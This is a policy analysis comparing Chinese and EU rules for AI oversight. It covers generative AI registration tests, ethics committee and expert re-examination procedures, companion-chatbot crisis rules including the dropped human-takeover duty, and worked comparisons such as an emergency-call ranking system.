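There is a reasonable case that registration makes services safer. An authority with no stake in the launch tests the model before the public can use it. Neither the EU's general-purpose rules nor self-assessment under the AI Act provides such a test. Some of the 31 risks are not political, including discrimination, danger to a user's health, and fraud-related harms such as the misuse of someone's likeness or personal data. Companies must get consent for personal information in their training data, run a complaints channel and let users opt out of having their inputs used for training. The process also produces trained staff, banks of test questions and a register of which companies offer which services. If the government decided to test whether models help with biological weapons, it could add questions to the existing procedure.

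Critics can answer that the standard's design shows what the regulator cares about most. It requires at least 50 test questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, and at least 20 for each of the other 14. Those 17 risks therefore account for 850 of the 1,130 questions the standard allocates by category, or 75%. The keyword library and the refusal tests need to cover only those 17. Bit Wise concludes that political censorship is the standard's "bottom line".

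One test consists of questions that a model should answer, and the model may refuse at most 5% of them. The questions cover subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The answers are still censored, because they must avoid harming the national image. The limit on refusals stops a company from passing by having its chatbot say nothing about politics, which pushes the company to train the model to give acceptable answers.

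The scope of the Measures also supports the critics. The Measures exempt models that the public can't use, which fits a rule about public opinion. A rule meant mainly to prevent catastrophic misuse would cover those models too, because a company's own staff or an intruder could still misuse them.

On this evidence, registration today is mainly a system for controlling content, with some consumer protection. The approval procedure may still have some value for safety, because regulators could use the same power to test models for other risks and keep them off the market. Other governments have found that power hard to obtain. But the last revision removed the most serious risks from the text, and the registration figures count approvals, so they don't measure whether registered services do less harm.

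### The planned AI law

China has no national law specifically on AI. The Interim Measures are departmental rules, which rank below laws passed by the legislature. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the country would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang also promised safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI, which could extend checks to models that never reach the public. A separate ethics review already applies to some AI research.

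The announcement followed two plans from May. The State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster work on comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The legislature's plan was more cautious. It told the relevant bodies to research and draft such legislation, which would be considered depending on circumstances. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes both plans. Neither gave a date for a vote.

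Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants security assessment and algorithm filing moved from departmental rules into higher-ranking law at a suitable time, to give them more authority and make enforcement more effective. In the same interview, which appears at greater length in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), he also argues for putting innovation first, with regulatory sandboxes and tolerance for errors. Dai Xin of Peking University wants the law to specify who decides what and by which procedure. For registration, that could mean publishing the grounds for refusal and defining which updates need a new assessment.

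## China: ethics committees and expert re-examination

Companies register a service once they have built it and want to open it to the public. China also requires an earlier check on some AI projects, usually by the ethics committee of the organisation doing the work. Ten government departments, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), set out the procedure in trial measures, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）*, dated 20 March 2026 and effective immediately. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* gives a full English translation.

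The committee approves a research or development plan, which must describe the intended product and its users. It does not approve the product's release or sign off on the AI's decisions. Unlike registration, the rules can also cover a model that a developer never offers to the public.

### Who needs a committee

The ethics Measures cover AI research, development and other activities in mainland China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They set no threshold for computation, measured capability or number of users. Matters they do not address fall under the general science ethics rules (*科技伦理审查办法（试行）*), which the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued in 2023. Under those rules, an organisation assesses its own project's risks, and the project leader applies for a review if the project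 is within their scope. An organisation that wrongly decides its project is harmless may therefore never apply.

Article 9 refers back to the 2023 rules, which require an ethics committee only if the organisation's research touches "ethically sensitive" fields. Neither document defines these fields. Geopolitechs overstates the requirement when it says that all universities, research institutions and companies that develop AI must set up a committee.

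A committee needs at least seven members, including both men and women and people from outside the organisation. Between them they must have expertise in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The organisation supplies the staff, offices and money, and must ensure that the committee can work independently. An organisation without a suitable committee hires a service centre, which local or national authorities set up within an existing institution to review other people's projects. Researchers with no employer must also use a service centre.

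Organisations working on a project together can recognise one another's reviews. This saves time, but a weak committee's approval can count for all of them. Liu Junrong, who heads a humanities and social sciences institute at Guangzhou Medical University, told 张 (2026, *AI与伦理*) that recognising a review does not mean skipping it. Liu was talking about medical research, and described the ability of its ethics committees as uneven even though they have existed for much longer than those for AI.

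### The application and the six criteria

Suppose a company wants to develop software that sets insulin doses for hospital patients without waiting for a doctor. Its application for ethics review must include a project plan that covers the algorithms, data sources, test methods, funding, expected product and intended patients. It must also include an ethical risk assessment, with plans for monitoring the risks and responding to emergencies, and a signed commitment to follow ethics and research-integrity rules.

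The committee then concentrates on six criteria.

| Criterion | What the committee might ask about the insulin software |
|---|---|
| Human well-being | Does the expected benefit to patients justify the risk of a wrong dose? |
| Fairness | Did the developers choose training data that represents older patients and women? |
| Controllability and trustworthiness | Does the software cope with a faulty sensor, and can a nurse intervene? |
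| Transparency and explainability | Does the company disclose how the software works and where it may fail? |
| Accountability | Do the logs allow an investigator to trace a wrong dose to its cause? |
| Privacy | Does the company protect patients' records during development and use? |

None of these has a defined passing standard, so two committees could review the same software and disagree about whether a nurse's ability to intervene within five minutes is enough, without either breaking the rules. Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, made a similar complaint in November 2026, when a national society for science ethics was founded. Jiang argued that ethical principles are hard to put into practice because they lack concrete measures (*凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*, Science and Technology Daily, 2026).

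The lack of numbers also has an advantage, because a committee can ask for evidence that fits the project, provided its members know what to ask for. A fixed test of 1,000 questions suits a chatbot but would be of little use for assessing an insulin pump. The committee doesn't have to run any tests itself.

### Votes and deadlines

At least five members must attend a review meeting, and they must represent the different kinds of expertise. Under the 2023 rules, any decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members present, which means four votes if five attend. Outside advisers can attend but not vote. The attendance rule does not clearly require an outside member to attend, so five employees could perhaps approve their own employer's project.

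The committee has 30 calendar days from accepting the application to approve the project, reject it, or ask for changes and review it again. The Chinese text requires this second review, although Geopolitechs translates the option as "approval after modification". The committee can extend the deadline in complex cases, and the Measures set no limit on the extension. An applicant who disagrees with the decision has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the committee finds the grounds sufficient, it must decide again within seven working days.

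Under the simplified procedure, two members can review projects no riskier than everyday life, small changes to an approved plan that don't worsen the balance of risk and benefit, and, in follow-up reviews, projects that have not changed much. If either member objects or has doubts, the case moves to a full meeting, so the two members cannot reject a project themselves.

In a public emergency such as an epidemic, the committee should generally finish its review within 72 hours. If the project also needs a second review by outside experts, the committee should finish its own part within 36 hours. The 2023 rules count the experts' time towards the 72 hours, which would leave the experts the remaining 36. The rules also forbid lowering the standard of review because of an emergency.

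### Three activities that need a second review

Expert re-examination is a second ethics review, organised by the government. An annex to the Measures makes it compulsory for developing:

- human–machine integration systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions, or life and health
- algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion and steer social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks

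The insulin software belongs in the last group, and a self-driving lorry presumably does too. A brain implant that regulates a patient's mood would be an obvious case of human–machine integration. A companion chatbot is a less clear case, because it may strongly affect a user's emotions without being physically integrated with them.

Whether a system is on the expert re-examination list depends on what it does to people and where it operates. The ability to help someone design a pathogen does not by itself put a model on the list, though the model might qualify on other grounds. MIIT and the Ministry of Science and Technology can change the list without amending the Measures.

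The organisation applies for re-examination after its own committee has approved the project. Companies owned by the central government, and universities, research institutes and hospitals directly under central bodies, apply to the relevant national department. Other organisations apply to the provincial authority, which assembles at least five experts in the technology, ethics, law and related fields. Members of the original committee may not take part. The authority can delegate the work to a service centre, but not to one that did the first review.

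The experts check whether the first committee's opinion complies with the law and ethics rules, and whether the committee assessed the risks and safeguards fully and reasonably. They can demand explanations from the committee and the researchers, but the rules do not require them to test the system. This review is a check on a committee that is too close to its employer. It is less useful for finding problems that the application doesn't mention, because the experts start from much the same file.

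The experts have 30 days to agree or disagree, and either opinion needs the support of two-thirds of the whole group. If five experts split three to two, neither side has enough votes, and the text doesn't provide for a deadlock.

### Who has the last word?

The decision then returns to the original committee or service centre, which must decide "according to" the experts' opinion. Neither set of rules explicitly requires the committee to follow that opinion, but the 2023 rules make it an offence to carry out a listed activity without passing both the ethics review and the re-examination. A committee that approved the insulin project over the experts' objection would probably expose the company to penalties, so the experts have something close to a veto. Geopolitechs calls the whole system a "quasi-administrative approval process", which describes the listed activities fairly well but the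 others poorly, because no official has to see those before they start.

If the company's committee accepts the application on 1 March, it should decide by 31 March. If the company applies for re-examination that same day, the experts should answer by 30 April. The Measures set no deadline for the committee's final decision. Two months would be a serious delay for a software company that releases a new version every few weeks, though it is not long in the development of a medical product.

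### Follow-up reviews

After approval, the committee or service centre must generally review the project again at least every 12 months, or every six months for projects on the list. It checks whether the researchers are following the plan, whether the safeguards work, and whether the risks have changed. It can suspend or end the project.

Between these reviews, the project's leader must report changes in risk. If the risk of a listed project changes significantly, as it would if the company decided to use the insulin software on children, the project needs a new ethics review and a new expert re-examination. For other projects, the committee decides whether a full new review is necessary.

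This is a real periodic assessment, which most registered chatbots and most self-assessed systems in the EU don't have. But it can be light, because the simplified procedure doesn't exclude listed projects. On a literal reading, two committee members could carry out the six-month review of the insulin software if the project had not changed much. The experts review the project again only if its risk changes significantly, and the person who has to report a change is also the person whose project could be stopped as a result.

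The schedule may also end too early. All three items on the list refer to research and development. Once the company has finished developing the software and sold it to 200 hospitals, it could argue that the listed activity is over, even though this is when the most patients are at risk. Other rules, such as those on medical devices, may then apply. But for a product without its own regulator, the follow-up reviews might stop.

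### The Article 26 waiver

Under Article 26, a project may skip expert re-examination if the government already controls the activity through registration, filing or administrative approval, and makes compliance with science ethics either a condition of approval or part of what the regulator supervises. The article's examples of areas where this may apply are deep synthesis (AI-generated or altered media), recommendation algorithms and generative AI services.

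MIIT's official explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), presents the waiver as a way to reduce the burden on companies. A company could reasonably argue that expert re-examination adds little, because the internet regulator tests a chatbot with its own questions before launch, whereas the experts would mostly read documents.

Expert re-examination happens while a project is still a plan, whereas registration happens when the product is nearly ready. A company that relies on a registration it hasn't yet obtained could spend a year building a system before anyone outside the company reviews it. Changing the training data at that point would be very expensive. The two procedures also use different criteria. The registration tests measure whether a model's answers contain forbidden or harmful content, but not whether the project is worth its risks or whether users can control the system.

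### How many chatbots still face expert review?

No official figure shows how many registered generative AI services and apps went through expert re-examination, so an estimate has to start from the wording of the rules.

Most public chatbots would come under re-examination, if at all, because of their influence on public opinion. The ethics list's criterion for such influence closely resembles the registration threshold but is slightly narrower, because it joins its two capabilities with "and" where the registration rule uses "or". A chatbot that meets this criterion therefore almost certainly has to register, and registration makes the waiver possible.

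It is less certain that registration satisfies the second condition. Article 26 names generative AI as an example, and Geopolitechs reports that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file their algorithms. Both suggest that it does. But the condition would be pointless if every registration met it automatically, and the article doesn't specify who decides. The authorities do not seem to have published a list of qualifying procedures.

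Probably very few public chatbots, and perhaps none, need expert re-examination for their influence on public opinion. The waiver covers only the re-examination, so the company's own committee must still review the project. A waived project also stays on the list, so the six-month interval should still apply.

This leaves the experts to review systems that do not need to register, such as surgical robots, brain implants and models that companies keep for internal use. Even some of these could be exempt, because the three areas in Article 26 are only examples, and another licensing procedure with an ethics condition might qualify. Oddly, a company may need expert approval for a highly persuasive model it develops for its own research, but not if it puts the same model into a public chatbot. The public version undergoes the regulator's tests, but those tests don't measure how persuasive it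 is.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The 2023 rules took effect on 1 December of that year and cover all of science, including experiments on people and animals. They list seven activities for expert re-examination. Four are in biology and medicine, and the other three are the AI activities on the 2026 list, in the same words. Expert review of these AI projects has therefore been compulsory, at least on paper, for three years.

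MIIT and ten other bodies published a draft of the AI rules in August 2025. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) is a translation of that draft. The final version differs from the draft in several ways.

| | 2023 general rules | August 2025 draft | 2026 Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a committee | Organisations whose AI research touches ethically sensitive fields | Organisations with the "necessary prerequisites" | Refers back to the 2023 test |
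| What the committee focuses on | General criteria, including data protection and fair algorithms | Five points, none on privacy | Six criteria, including privacy |
| Risks the applicant must assess | Possible ethical risks | Risks from intended use, misuse and abuse | Risks from the expected application |
| Can one service centre do both reviews of a project? | No rule on service centres doing both | Not prohibited | No |
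| What can replace re-examination | Administrative approval and similar controls | Also registration and filing | Same as the draft |

Two of these changes make the system stricter. An organisation can no longer avoid having a committee by arguing that it lacks the means, although it can still use a service centre if its own committee cannot do the work. A service centre can no longer check its own work. The final version also adds the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws to the grounds for punishing violations.

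The final text, by contrast, weakens the risk assessment by removing the one phrase that required every applicant to consider misuse. Under the draft, the developer of a voice-cloning tool would have had to consider how fraudsters might use it, whereas under the final text it could describe only the audiobooks it expects customers to make. A good committee would still ask about fraud, and the applicant must still plan for risks that might arise. But the removal is strange, because much of the danger from a capable general-purpose model lies in misuse.

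The broader waiver was already in the draft. The 2023 version also ended with a sentence requiring regulators and the organisation concerned to take strict responsibility for ethics whenever they skipped re-examination, but the AI rules omit that sentence.

### Is anyone applying the rules?

There is evidence of activity but almost no evidence of results. There seem to be no public figures on how many AI ethics committees, service centres or expert re-examinations there have been, or how many projects committees have refused.

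The government should have some of these figures. An organisation must register its committee on a national platform within 30 days of setting it up, and a listed project within 30 days of its approval. It must also report on the previous year by 31 March, so the first reports on the 2026 Measures are due in spring 2027. But because organisations only have to register projects after approval, even the ministry might not know how often committees reject them unless the annual reports mention refusals.

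MIIT also ran a pilot from 1 June to 30 November 2026 in provinces that host national zones for AI innovation. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* reports that each province nominated one or two cities, and that each provincial authority had to carry out at least three expert reviews during the pilot. If ten provinces took part and did the minimum, they would have carried out 30 expert reviews, far fewer than the generative AI services that registered over the same period.

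MIIT planned to monitor the pilot monthly and collect a summary report from each city at the end. Cities that do well can receive publicity and financial support. This may encourage them to set up committees and complete reviews, but a city that wants to attract AI companies has little reason to publicize the projects it stopped. Chengdu Economic Daily's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查与服务实践* (2026) reports that vice-minister Xin Guobin confirmed on 26 August that several cities were carrying out ethics reviews, but it gives no numbers. The pilot ended only days ago, so the lack of published results in early December is not suspicious in itself.

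Some companies have responded. The social app Soul set up an AI ethics and governance committee in June, according to 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026). Because a committee is easy to announce, its existence is weak evidence that it would stop a profitable product.

Committees may also get help from software. In July, developers at the World AI Conference in Shanghai launched a new version of Yijian, an AI agent system for ethics review, which now covers AI ethics, mainly in medicine (CCTV News, *伦理协同规则 中国人工智能治理走在最前沿*, 2026). It could help an inexperienced committee notice missing documents or overlooked risks. But members who accept its assessment without reading the application would be showing automation bias when they are supposed to be checking whether people can control an AI system.

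## China: when a person must take over from an AI service

An ethics committee reviews a companion chatbot at the planning stage. Since 15 July 2026, China has also had rules on what the company must do when a user tells the finished chatbot that they want to die. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued them in April 2026 as the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services. The December 2025 draft required a person to take over such a conversation, but the final version does not.

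The companion rules cover services that offer the public continuous emotional interaction by imitating a person's personality, way of thinking and communication style. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research unless these involve such interaction. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) translates the rules in full.

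The final text added the word "continuous", which matters because people also confide in general chatbots. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a test that the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed for the draft. An interaction would count as emotional if the system met at least two of three conditions: it actively recognises emotions, the result affects its answers, and it has a "structured empathetic style". An office assistant that notices a user is upset and softens its tone would meet the first two. Under the final text, someone would still have to decide whether the interaction was continuous.

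### What triggers a security assessment

Under Article 22, a provider must carry out a security assessment when:

- it launches a companion service or adds related functions
- new technology leads to a major change in the service
- the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
- there are security risks that may affect national security, public interests "or the like"
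- the regulators prescribe other circumstances

The internet regulator's national or provincial offices can also order an assessment.

The launch trigger has no minimum size, so even a start-up with 50 users needs an assessment. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) interprets the trigger as requiring companies to finish the assessment and submit the report before launch, though the text of the rule is less explicit about timing. App stores must check a companion app's assessment and refuse to list apps that break the rules, so a company that needs an app store has to do the assessment first. A company that offers its chatbot only on its own website does not face that check.

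The risk trigger is narrower than in the draft, which also listed risks to the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organisations, and a lack of safety measures. A regulator could still read "or the like" to cover harm to individuals. But the provider usually judges first, and it can now argue more easily that harm to a few users does not affect the public interest.

### What the assessment covers and who reads it

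The assessment must cover the service's safety measures, its training data, and how it identifies users in extreme situations and responds to them. It must also cover the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service, protections for minors and older people, how the provider handles complaints, and whether it has fixed major problems found earlier.

The provider does the assessment itself and sends the report to the provincial office of the internet regulator, which shares the information with other departments. The companion rules don't set a pass mark or require the office to approve the report before launch. Many of these services must also meet the test criteria for registering generative AI, which do set a pass mark.

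Each year, the provincial office reviews the reports on paper and verifies the facts. If a provider hasn't done a required assessment, the office must order it to do one by a deadline, and can inspect the company on site if necessary. The provider does not have to test its service again for this yearly review, so the review is not a full periodic assessment. If the service changes little and stays small, its first assessment could remain the only one for years.

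A self-assessment might also help a company avoid a stricter review. Han Kun's *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), a law firm's commentary, argues that companion robots may need expert re-examination because they affect users' emotions. But it suggests that a company could use the waiver in the ethics rules if it has completed the security assessment and algorithm filing, and the filing meets the waiver's condition on ethics. The companion rules require providers to have an ethics review system, but ethics is not on the list of what the assessment must cover. A company's report on itself would be a poor substitute for the judgement of outside experts.

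### From human takeover to "necessary intervention measures"

Article 11 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's draft required a human to take over the conversation (由人工接管对话) when a user clearly proposed suicide, self-harm or something similarly extreme. Article 13 of the final text replaced it.

| Situation | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The user shows extreme emotions | Take necessary measures to intervene | Promptly generate soothing content and encourage the user to seek help |
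| The user clearly expresses an intention to attempt suicide or self-harm | A person takes over, and the provider contacts the user's guardian or emergency contact | The provider takes "necessary intervention measures", such as offering assistance, and contacts the guardian or emergency contact |
| The user's property is at risk | Send soothing messages, encourage the user to seek help and offer professional assistance | If the loss is major, intervene and contact the guardian or emergency contact |
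| What the security assessment examines | Includes human takeover | Includes "intervention management" |

Neither Geopolitechs' English translation of the final text nor City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026) contains a duty for a human to take over. When a provider intervenes, it may still choose to have a person take over. Providers also need content-management staff in proportion to their size, but those staff don't have to talk to users.

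Suppose a woman tells her AI companion at two in the morning that she intends to kill herself. Under the draft, an employee would have had to join the conversation. Under the final rules, software could probably meet every requirement by recognising the message, showing her a crisis line number, and texting the sister she named as her emergency contact when she registered. If the sister is asleep, it is possible that no one will read either message before morning.

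The duty to contact someone became broader in one respect. Read literally, it also requires a provider to alert the emergency contact of an adult who mentions having lost their savings on the stock market. The text doesn't define a "major" loss or limit the provision to victims of fraud, though it may be meant for them.

The draft also required a provider that found a user in serious danger to restrict, suspend or end the service for that user and report to the authorities. This could have cut off a desperate person from the only thing they were talking to. The final version instead requires a provider to restrict functions or stop the service when the service itself poses a major risk. That is a better rule, although the provider now only has to keep records and no longer has to report the problem.

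### Would human takeover have worked?

Singer and Sheehan called the takeover requirement "striking and logistically complicated". After it was removed, the consultancy Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter AI Safety in China (*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, 2026) that the final version had dropped requirements that would have been difficult to implement at scale. Neither source gives figures, so a rough calculation may help.

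Suppose a service has one million monthly users, and 1,000 of them express a real intention to harm themselves in a given month. The detection software catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others:

- correct alerts: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900
- false alerts: 999,000 × 0.005 = 4,995

That makes 5,895 takeovers a month. At half an hour each, they would take about 2,950 hours, or the work of 18 full-time employees, which a company with a million users could probably afford. A start-up with 10,000 users would have only about 59 takeovers a month, but it would still need someone on duty day and night. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees. The feasibility objection is therefore strongest for small companies, unless they can share a crisis team.

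The false alerts also affect privacy, because about 85% of the takeovers in this example would interrupt people who were not in danger, such as someone writing a sad story with their AI companion. Better software would reduce that share, and the draft required a takeover only after an explicit statement. But people also make such statements in jokes, song lyrics and role-play.

Even a correct alert could do harm. Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum, who pointed out that a person suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make the situation worse. Xin Yanyan, deputy secretary-general of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, explains in an interview published by the center, *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), that users come to trust AI companions with their innermost thoughts.

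Defenders of the draft put more weight on protecting life. In an official commentary summarised in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology named protecting life and safety as one of the draft's three aims. He pointed to lawsuits alleging that the American service Character.AI had induced teenagers to attempt suicide. He also listed leaks of users' most intimate thoughts among the main risks, but the summary contains no direct answer to Daum's point. Xin accepts that providers inevitably have to intervene, and considers the balance between protection and users' autonomy an open question.

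The final rules only partly answer the privacy objection. They require the provider to alert a relative or friend, rather than bring a stranger into the conversation. For someone whose distress comes from a violent parent or partner, alerting that person could be much worse than involving a trained stranger. Users who know about the rule may also hide their thoughts or register a false contact. The provider must protect privacy when it intervenes, but the rules don't specify how much of a conversation it may pass on.

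In a less intrusive arrangement, the software would respond at once and ask whether the user wants to talk to a person, while a trained employee would check the alert before anyone contacts the family. The final text seems to permit this as long as the check is quick. It would take nearly as much staff time as a takeover, though, and companies have little financial reason to pay for it. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, for violations that harm someone's life or health. The authorities can also order a company to stop the service, which would worry most companies more than the fine.

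### User numbers as a threshold

A user count has advantages as a review threshold. The company already has the number, the regulator can compare it with server logs or app-store data, and nobody has to agree on how dangerous the service is. This threshold also doesn't discourage safety work, whereas if it were a number of suicide alerts, a company could avoid review by making its detection software less sensitive.

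Reaching 100,000 monthly users also triggers a second assessment. At launch, a service has no complaints to examine and no record of how long people use it. By the second assessment, the provider can check whether its crisis response worked in actual cases.

But the number of users is a poor measure of severe harm, because it ignores who the users are. If 0.1% of a companion app's 120,000 monthly users expressed suicidal intentions each month, that would be 120 people. A companion app for bereaved people with only 8,000 users would have more, 160, if 2% of them did.

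| | General companion | Companion for the bereaved |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 120,000 | 8,000 |
| Users expressing suicidal intentions each month | 120 | 160 |
| Reaches the user threshold? | Yes | No |

The smaller app has more users in danger, but it must be assessed at launch, when it has no such cases to examine, and perhaps never again. The draft's trigger for risks to individuals' rights and interests would have suited this app well, so removing that trigger is more damaging than it first appears.

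The legal scholars 董慧娟 and 汪彬 argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026) that the rules use a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups and should also consider users' mental condition. The special protections currently cover only minors and older people, so a 35-year-old with severe depression does not qualify. The scholars also propose a risk test in advance. Companies would have to collect very sensitive health information to assess each user's mental condition, but a risk test could consider whom the service is designed for. A regulator could then require regular assessments of any AI companion marketed to bereaved or depressed people, whatever its size.

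The threshold is unclear too. The rules don't define an active user or say whether a company with several apps must add up their users, so two apps with 90,000 users each might both stay below the threshold. They also don't clearly require another assessment when a service grows from 100,000 users to ten million, although it would then affect far more people and might attract a different kind of user.

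### Professional decisions and AI agents

Under Article 31, a companion service that also provides health care or financial services must follow the rules of the departments that regulate those fields. Whether a companion may recommend a medicine without a doctor's approval therefore depends on health law. The companion rules do not themselves require a person to make such decisions, but any health rule that requires this still applies.

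The main recent document on AI agents is the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, non-binding guidance that the government issued on 14 September 2026. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law explains that the new version pays closer attention to agents because their actions on a computer can affect the real world. Wen argues that safety measures should match the specific risks. On that principle, an agent that can transfer money should be under closer human control than one that sorts photographs, but Wen does not mention any rule requiring a person to approve an agent's actions.

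The standards committee TC260 has been more specific. AI Safety in China reports that TC260's 90-page study of agents identifies 11 threats and proposes measures including limits on what an agent may do by itself and "system intervention mechanisms". The study also proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. These would cover subjects such as testing agents, classifying their applications by security level and making several agents work together safely.

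Ignoring the framework or the study does not in itself break the law. But Wen expects that regulators may use the framework as a benchmark when supervising products, and China has already used recommended standards this way when registering chatbots. If a future standard required an agent to get its user's confirmation before making a large payment, and regulators made that standard part of registration, decision sign-off could become compulsory in practice without a new law.

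## How the EU and Chinese rules compare

China already applies all three of its sets of rules, while the EU so far applies only its rules for the most capable general-purpose models. A company that sells AI products in both markets therefore faces more compulsory review in China. The EU will probably require more review than it does now once its high-risk rules start in December 2027.

| | EU: high-risk assessment | EU: human oversight | EU: most capable models | China: registration | China: ethics review | China: companion rules |
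|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Listed use, or AI in a product that needs a third-party check | Same | Over 10^25 training operations, or designation | Public generative AI service that could sway opinion | AI research or development with ethical risks | Launch, major change, user numbers or security risk |
| Reviewer | Provider; a notified body in some cases | Provider designs it, deployer staffs it | Provider, usually with outside evaluators | Provider, then the regulator | Ethics committee; also government-organised experts for listed activities | Provider |
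| Power to stop release | Notified body, where there is one | None of its own | Provider; the AI Office can act afterwards | Regulator | Committee; experts have close to a veto | No approval step, but app stores can refuse the app |
| Human role in use | See next column | Able to override and stop; two people confirm biometric matches | None for single outputs | Monitoring staff | None fixed | Crisis response, which software may handle |
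| Repetition | After substantial modification; certificates expire after four or five years at most | Continuous | Every six months under the Code, with exceptions; after changes and incidents | After changes | Every 12 months, or six for listed activities | After a trigger; yearly check of reports |
| Publicity | Public database, with exceptions | None of its own | Summaries, where necessary | Names and basic details | None required | None required |
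| In force | December 2027 (listed uses), August 2028 (products) | Same | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | August 2023 | March 2026; expert review since December 2023 | July 2026 |

Of the six, only Chinese registration has a public authority routinely test a finished product before release. The EU comes close only for biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions, because a market surveillance authority may have to assess those systems.

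### A system that ranks emergency calls

Suppose a public ambulance service buys a company's software, which reads live transcripts of emergency calls and ranks them by urgency. A dispatcher sees the ranked queue and can change the order.

Annex III of the AI Act lists this use. From December 2027 the company will have to test the software, but it will also approve the release itself. It would struggle to claim the exemption for preparatory work, because the ranking largely determines who gets an ambulance first. Before first using the software, the ambulance service must assess the impact on fundamental rights and register its use. It must also tell callers that it uses the software. The Act doesn't specify how, but a public notice would be kinder than a recorded message during an emergency call.

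While the software is in use, a trained dispatcher must be able to reorder the queue or switch the software off safely. The AI Act doesn't require anyone to approve each ranking, but Article 22 of the GDPR might, since a low rank can delay an ambulance. At 30 seconds a call, reviewing 1,000 calls a day would take about eight hours of staff time, which a city could afford. But if a motorway pile-up produced 200 calls in ten minutes, ten dispatchers would have to do nothing but review rankings. A law authorising automatic ranking, with suitable safeguards, could remove the need to review every call.

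A self-assessment doesn't expire, so the company needs a new one only when it substantially modifies the software. But if the software also counts as a medical device, the company must follow the medical-device procedure under the 2026 amendments in Osborne Clarke's merged text, which may involve a notified body and a certificate that expires.

To protect life and health, the Act also lets a market surveillance authority allow a system into use before its conformity assessment is complete, but only if the authority itself concludes that the system meets the requirements. An ambulance service that urgently needed the software in a disaster could therefore face an outside check that the ordinary procedure lacks. If there is an imminent threat to life, civil protection authorities can start using a system and ask for permission afterwards.

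In China, the company probably doesn't have to register the software, because dispatchers use it rather than the public and it has no obvious influence on public opinion. The other possible requirement is ethics review, which must include expert re-examination for "highly autonomous" decision-making systems in situations involving safety or health risks. Software that dispatches ambulances by itself clearly meets that description. If the software only ranks calls, the company could argue that the dispatcher decides. Only the company's own committee would then review the project, if it needs ethics review at all.

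Follow-up reviews take place every six months if the software is on the list and every 12 months if it isn't. Either way, they might stop when development ends. The ethics rules don't give the dispatcher a specific task. They only require the committee to consider whether users can control the system and intervene.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a dispatcher therefore doesn't change the software's high-risk status in the EU, but in China it may remove the only outside review. If the software is autonomous, China brings in independent experts before the company builds it, while the EU may never require an outside opinion. The EU rules are better at catching mistakes in how the ambulance service uses the software, such as untrained staff or no plan for a breakdown.

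### A companion chatbot with 1.2 million registered users

China has stricter rules for companion chatbots than the EU. Before launch, the company must assess its own safety measures, send the report to the provincial internet regulator and file its algorithm. It must also have an ethics review system. If it trained its own model, it needs national registration, and the regulator tests the model.

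If the app runs on another company's registered model, local registration is enough. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, describe this lighter procedure as mainly record-keeping, without prior approval of the substance. Two apps that seem identical to a user can therefore get very different scrutiny. The regulator has tested the borrowed model, but perhaps not the persona the app's maker built on it.

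The chatbot needs another self-assessment for passing one million registered users. The rules don't specify whether an earlier assessment, done for reaching 100,000 monthly users, would count. After that, the rules set no fixed date for new tests. The provincial office checks assessment reports every year, and City-Yuwa's translation of the companion rules also includes a yearly inspection of the algorithm filing. The rules don't require an employee to join a conversation with a suicidal user. The app must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and it can't offer virtual partners to minors.

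A text-only companion app isn't on the EU's high-risk list. The company has to tell users that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, and the Act's bans on harmful manipulation apply. Nobody has to approve or oversee the app, and no review is required, however many users it has. If the underlying model is among the most capable, its developer must assess systemic risks, which under the Code include harmful manipulation. That assessment may not cover how another company's app uses the model.

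The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) sees a parallel between the EU's duty to disclose AI and China's, but notes that China's rules on AI companions deal specifically with continuous emotional interaction. For companions, this protection is more important than disclosure, because a user who knows the chatbot is software can still become dependent on it.

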